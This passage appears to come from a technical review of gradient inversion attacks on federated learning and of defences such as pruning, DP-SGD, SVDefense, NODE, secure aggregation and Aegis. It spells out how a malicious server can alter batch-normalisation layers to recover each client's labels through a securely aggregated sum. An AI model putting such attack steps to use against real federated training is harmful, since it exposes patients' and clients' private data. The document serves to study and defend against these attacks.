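InstaHide also slows the attack. Huang and colleagues estimated that recovering one image from a client with 5,000 would take 934 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes without the defence. However, the 934 hours would recover all 5,000 images, which would take about ten hours without InstaHide, in batches of 128. InstaHide therefore increases the computing time roughly 3,700 times for an attacker who wants one image, but only about 95 times for an attacker who wants the whole dataset.

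Neither pruning nor input mixing does much to hide labels. For a single image, no row of the last layer's weight gradient has a larger entry, in absolute value, than the true class's row. In the earlier three-class example, the rows were (0.4, 0, 0.2), (1.0, 0, 0.5) and (−1.4, 0, −0.7). A client that deleted everything except the largest entry would still send −1.4, which identifies class 3. In a batch, pruning may hide a class with few images, but if the features are non-negative, any remaining negative entry still proves that its class is present. MixUp and InstaHide blend labels in the same way, and both leave the overall class proportions almost unchanged.

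### Attackers who know the defence

In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2023), Yue and colleagues rebuilt images from gradients that clients had compressed, pruned or perturbed with noise. They argued against treating privacy as a by-product of compression.

Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, showed how easily an attacker can adapt. A pruned gradient shows which entries the client deleted, because they are zero. The attacker deletes the same entries from the trial gradient and matches the rest. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for MNIST digits:

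| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Soteria (prunes 80% of the entries in fully connected layers) | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Dual gradient pruning (removes the smallest 75% and largest 5%) | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| PRECODE (adds a layer with random outputs) | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| CENSOR (randomises the gradient in early epochs) | 8.2 | 16.4 |

The attacker searched for PRECODE's random values along with the image, and waited for the client to switch CENSOR off. Dual gradient pruning removes large entries partly to hide the labels, but Luo and colleagues measured only image leakage. Huang and colleagues' pruning thresholds may be too low unless their attack skipped the deleted entries.

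### Clipping and noise

Noise is harder to undo, because the attacker can't tell which part of a gradient entry is noise. DP-SGD usually adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the sum of the clipped gradients, where $C$ is the clipping limit. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller $\epsilon$, which means a stronger privacy guarantee. Each further round of training weakens the guarantee, because the server sees another noisy gradient computed from the same data.

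The usual objection to adding noise is that it lowers accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, stopping the attack in early tests on CIFAR-10 took so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 30%. Better pre-training and very large batches, such as 4,096 images, reduce this drop in accuracy.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested a simpler scheme on their chest X-ray clients. They set the standard deviation of the noise to a chosen noise level times the 95th percentile of the absolute values of the update's entries. Only the client with a single image leaked, and it kept leaking up to a noise level of about 25. At a level of 20, the attacker could still pick out the correct X-ray from all the clients' images.

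When an attack compares whole gradients with millions of entries, much of the random error averages out, even if the noise is 20 times larger than nearly every entry. The larger clients hadn't leaked even without noise, so the experiment shows a benefit only for the very exposed client with one image. Test accuracy fell as the noise increased. DP-SGD also stopped the leak from that client, but reduced accuracy further.

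Hatamizadeh and colleagues call their simpler scheme a differential-privacy protocol, but it gives no formal guarantee. It doesn't clip the update, so nothing limits how much one image can change the update, and the amount of noise depends on the private data.

### What a differential-privacy guarantee covers

The standard DP-SGD guarantee applies to one example at a time, so it protects both the pixels and the label of any particular scan. It gives far less protection to the proportion of scans with each label, because that depends on many scans.

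Suppose a client starts with an untrained two-class model and trains it on 100 scans. Each scan moves the disease class's bias entry by $0.3C$, downwards if it shows the disease and upwards if it doesn't. The total is $-6C$ with 60 diseased scans, $-5.4C$ with 59 and $+6C$ with 40. Noise with a standard deviation of $C$ easily hides the difference between 60 and 59, but not the difference between 60 and 40. So the server can estimate the number of diseased scans with a typical error of about two.

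The definition of differential privacy allows for this, because the guarantee weakens from $\epsilon$ to $k\epsilon$ when $\delta$ is zero and two datasets differ in $k$ examples. With $\epsilon = 1$, changing one scan can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. Changing 20 scans can multiply it by up to about 485 million, so the guarantee gives no meaningful protection to the 20 scans as a group.

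Protecting the proportions requires client-level privacy, in which the two datasets being compared differ in all of one client's data. The client clips its whole update and adds enough noise to hide all of it. If a client had to add all of this noise itself, the noise would hide most of what the model could learn from that client. With secure aggregation, each client can add less noise because the server sees only the sum of the updates. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. Noise that the server adds after aggregation protects the finished model from outsiders but hides nothing from the server.

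### SVDefense

Luo and colleagues designed SVDefense to change every gradient entry irreversibly. Each client applies a singular value decomposition to each layer's gradient, which splits it into pieces of decreasing size, and sends only the largest pieces. Clients with unbalanced classes send fewer pieces, because Luo and colleagues found such clients easier to attack.

With one CIFAR-10 image and one local step, SVDefense reduced the SSIM of the reconstruction from 0.84 to 0.14, while Gaussian noise reduced it to 0.25. With full-size ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer, SVDefense reduced SSIM from 0.49 to 0.05. Luo and colleagues also tested an attacker who had data from the same distribution as the client's and trained a network to reverse the defence. This attacker's reconstructions reached an SSIM of only 0.15 on CIFAR-10. In a speech-command test, accuracy was 79.9% with SVDefense,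 78.0% without any defence and at most 53.5% with noise. Sending fewer pieces also reduced communication by 24% to 49%.

SVDefense can still leak labels. For one image, the last layer's weight gradient has rank 1, so keeping only the largest singular component preserves the whole gradient, and iDLG's rule still works. With larger batches, SVDefense distorts the gradient, but the client also sends the overall size of each output channel's gradient, and in the last layer each output channel corresponds to a class. The client also sends a number that Luo and colleagues chose because it tracks how balanced the client's classes are.

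### The unified control framework and NODE

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, treat pruning, noise and similar defences as different functions applied to the same gradient. For each defence, they ask whether training still reaches a good model and whether the altered gradient stays far enough from the true one. Fixed noise keeps training from reaching a good model because the noise dominates as gradients shrink late in training. Pruning still allows training to reach a good model, but it can't guarantee enough distance from the true gradient.

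Their own defence, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient $g$ and scales it to the gradient's length:

$$g' = g + \|g\|\tan\theta\; u$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $g$. The angle $\theta$ sets the cosine similarity between $g$ and $g'$. At a similarity of 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

Ren and Zhang tested NODE on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which are easier to attack. They used five attacks, including CI-Net, which fits an image generator to the gradient. The CIFAR-10 results were:

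| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | Mean SSIM, five attacks | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 0.546 | 0.987 |
| 90% pruned | 89.7 | 0.220 | 0.851 |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise setting | 85.1 | 0.174 | 0.293 |
| NODE, similarity 0.2 | 90.3 | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| NODE, similarity 0.1 | 89.3 | 0.062 | 0.079 |

On chest X-rays, the stronger version of NODE cut CI-Net's SSIM from 0.951 to 0.058 and lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3%. On ImageNet it cut the mean SSIM from 0.257 to 0.023, though that test didn't measure accuracy.

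These are good results for images, but all five attacks predate the defence, and Ren and Zhang's privacy theorem doesn't hold. They state that NODE has the same differential-privacy guarantee as DP-SGD, provided that no example's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. That assumption is doubtful late in training, when individual gradients can cancel in the average. Even if it holds, the length of NODE's output reveals the exact length of the private gradient. At a similarity of 0.2, the output is always five times as long as the private gradient. If one dataset gives a gradient of length 1.00 and another, differing in one image, gives 1.01, the outputs have lengths 5.00 and 5.05, and an observer can tell them apart every time, which differential privacy doesn't allow.

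NODE's noise may also leave labels readable. If the noise is ten times as long as the gradient and spread over the roughly 11 million entries of a ResNet-18, the noise in each entry is about 0.3% of the gradient's length, so a bias entry as large as 1% of that length would stand out clearly. The SSIM scores don't show whether any of the attacks recovered the labels.

### What secure aggregation hides

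If 100 clients each train on one batch of 64 images, secure aggregation gives an honest-but-curious server the equivalent of one gradient from 6,400 images. Gradient matching is unlikely to reconstruct photographs from that. The server also can't recover exact label counts, because it would have to know each class's mean prediction to within 0.00008. It can still estimate the overall label proportions, but can't attribute them to a particular client.

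The protection from secure aggregation depends on the number of clients. With two hospitals, it hides each hospital's update from the server but not from the other hospital. A hospital that receives the new global model can work out the average update, subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's exact update. Huang and colleagues note that curious clients can attack the returned model this way even under homomorphic encryption.

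### Tracing labels to clients through the sum

A malicious server can largely isolate one client's gradient despite secure aggregation. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack in which the server sends the normal model to a target client and altered models to everyone else. The altered models produce gradients of almost zero, so the sum is nearly the target's own gradient. The other clients can easily notice their near-zero gradients, though.

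Wang and colleagues designed a less conspicuous attack that recovers labels from every client at once. The server alters the parameters of one batch-normalisation layer so that the features entering the last layer hardly depend on the images. The layer outputs $\gamma \hat x + \beta$ for a normalised activation $\hat x$, so if $\gamma$ is tiny compared with $\beta$, the output is close to $\beta$ for any image. The server gives each client a different version of the model and, in advance, runs random data through that version to find the client's feature vector $h_u$ and predicted probabilities $p_u$.

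Because all of client $u$'s images now share one feature vector, its last-layer weight gradient is simply its bias gradient $d_u$ times $h_u^{\top}$. The server receives the sum:

$$G = \sum_u d_u h_u^{\top}$$

It knows $G$ and every $h_u$, so it can solve for each $d_u$. The counting identity then gives the labels.

Suppose clients A and B each have four images, with feature vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). For one class, the row of the summed gradient is (0, 0.6). If the clients' bias gradients for this class are $a$ and $b$, then $2a + b = 0$ and $a + 2b = 0.6$, so $a = -0.2$ and $b = 0.4$. The server knows that its altered models predict this class with probability 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. A therefore has $4(0.3 + 0.2) = 2$ images of this class, and B has $4(0.4 - 0.4) = 0$.

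Wang and colleagues report 100% accuracy in recovering labels on various datasets and architectures, and partial recovery when clients add other defences. The result is credible because the server has chosen the mean prediction, whereas an honest-but-curious server would have to guess it.

The attack relies on strong assumptions: the server must be malicious and able to send each client a different model, and the clients must use FedSGD. FedAvg should make the attack less accurate because clients take several local steps, and after the first one their features and predictions are no longer the ones the server set. The server also needs at least as many features as clients to separate them, which limits the attack to 512 clients per round for a ResNet-18. The attack targets only labels, and making the features independent of the images probably removes most of what the gradient would have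 revealed about the pixels.

### Defences against a malicious server

*Aegis* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defends against malicious servers that try to recover images. Like ARES, the attacks it addresses isolate images by giving neurons different thresholds, here for a property such as brightness. These neurons are in a fully connected layer at the front of the network, and the attacks work even on a securely aggregated sum. With 1,024 neurons, most images in a batch of 64 fall alone between two thresholds, so the server recovers them exactly. In Aegis, each client fills the gaps between thresholds with 2,048 synthetic images, computes their gradient once per epoch and includes it in its update.

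Against one such attack, Robbing the Fed, the share of images recovered with a PSNR above 18 dB fell sharply, while accuracy hardly moved:

| Data | Images recovered, no defence (%) | Images recovered, Aegis (%) | Accuracy, no defence / Aegis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 89.1 | 9.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 |
| Abdominal CT | 82.8 | 11.6 | 58.6 / 58.8 |
| Colon tissue | 78.1 | 9.4 | 57.3 / 57.2 |

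Aegis also weakened two related attacks, LOKI and Scale-MIA, on CIFAR-10. It still leaves about one image in ten exposed. In the CIFAR-10 test, the images that Robbing the Fed recovered had an average SSIM of 0.99, so the defence failed for those images. A server can also widen its layer, which forces clients to generate more images without knowing how many they need. At about five seconds per image, generating the first 2,048 takes nearly three hours, though clients can reuse them in later rounds.

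When Zhang and colleagues tested noise with a stated $\epsilon$ of 1, Robbing the Fed still recovered 84% of the CIFAR-10 images. A true differential privacy guarantee at that level would make this practically impossible, so their noise can't have provided it.

Aegis may even make some label information easier to infer. Clients generate equal numbers of images for each class they hold. This obscures the real class proportions, but it adds hundreds of examples of each of those classes and none of any other. The server could then use Wang and colleagues' attack to find exactly which classes each client has.

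Clients can also try to detect when a malicious server has altered the model. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti et al., 2026) studied four recent attacks of this kind that their designers had presented as stealthy. It found that clients could detect them with checks that need little computation, which look for statistically improbable weights and for unusual losses or gradients during training.

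Similar checks should work against Wang and colleagues' attack after training has started. A model that gives every image almost the same features also gives every image almost the same prediction, so a client could detect it by classifying a few different images. This test is less conclusive in the first round, because an untrained model's predictions barely vary. Clients could also use a channel the server doesn't control to compare fingerprints of the models they received. If they all had the same altered model, the server could still count the labels exactly, but only for the whole group.

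The privacy guarantee from client-level noise doesn't depend on detecting a server that alters the model. Clipping limits how much any client can contribute to the sum, whatever weights the server sends, so the guarantee holds as long as enough honest clients add their share of the noise.
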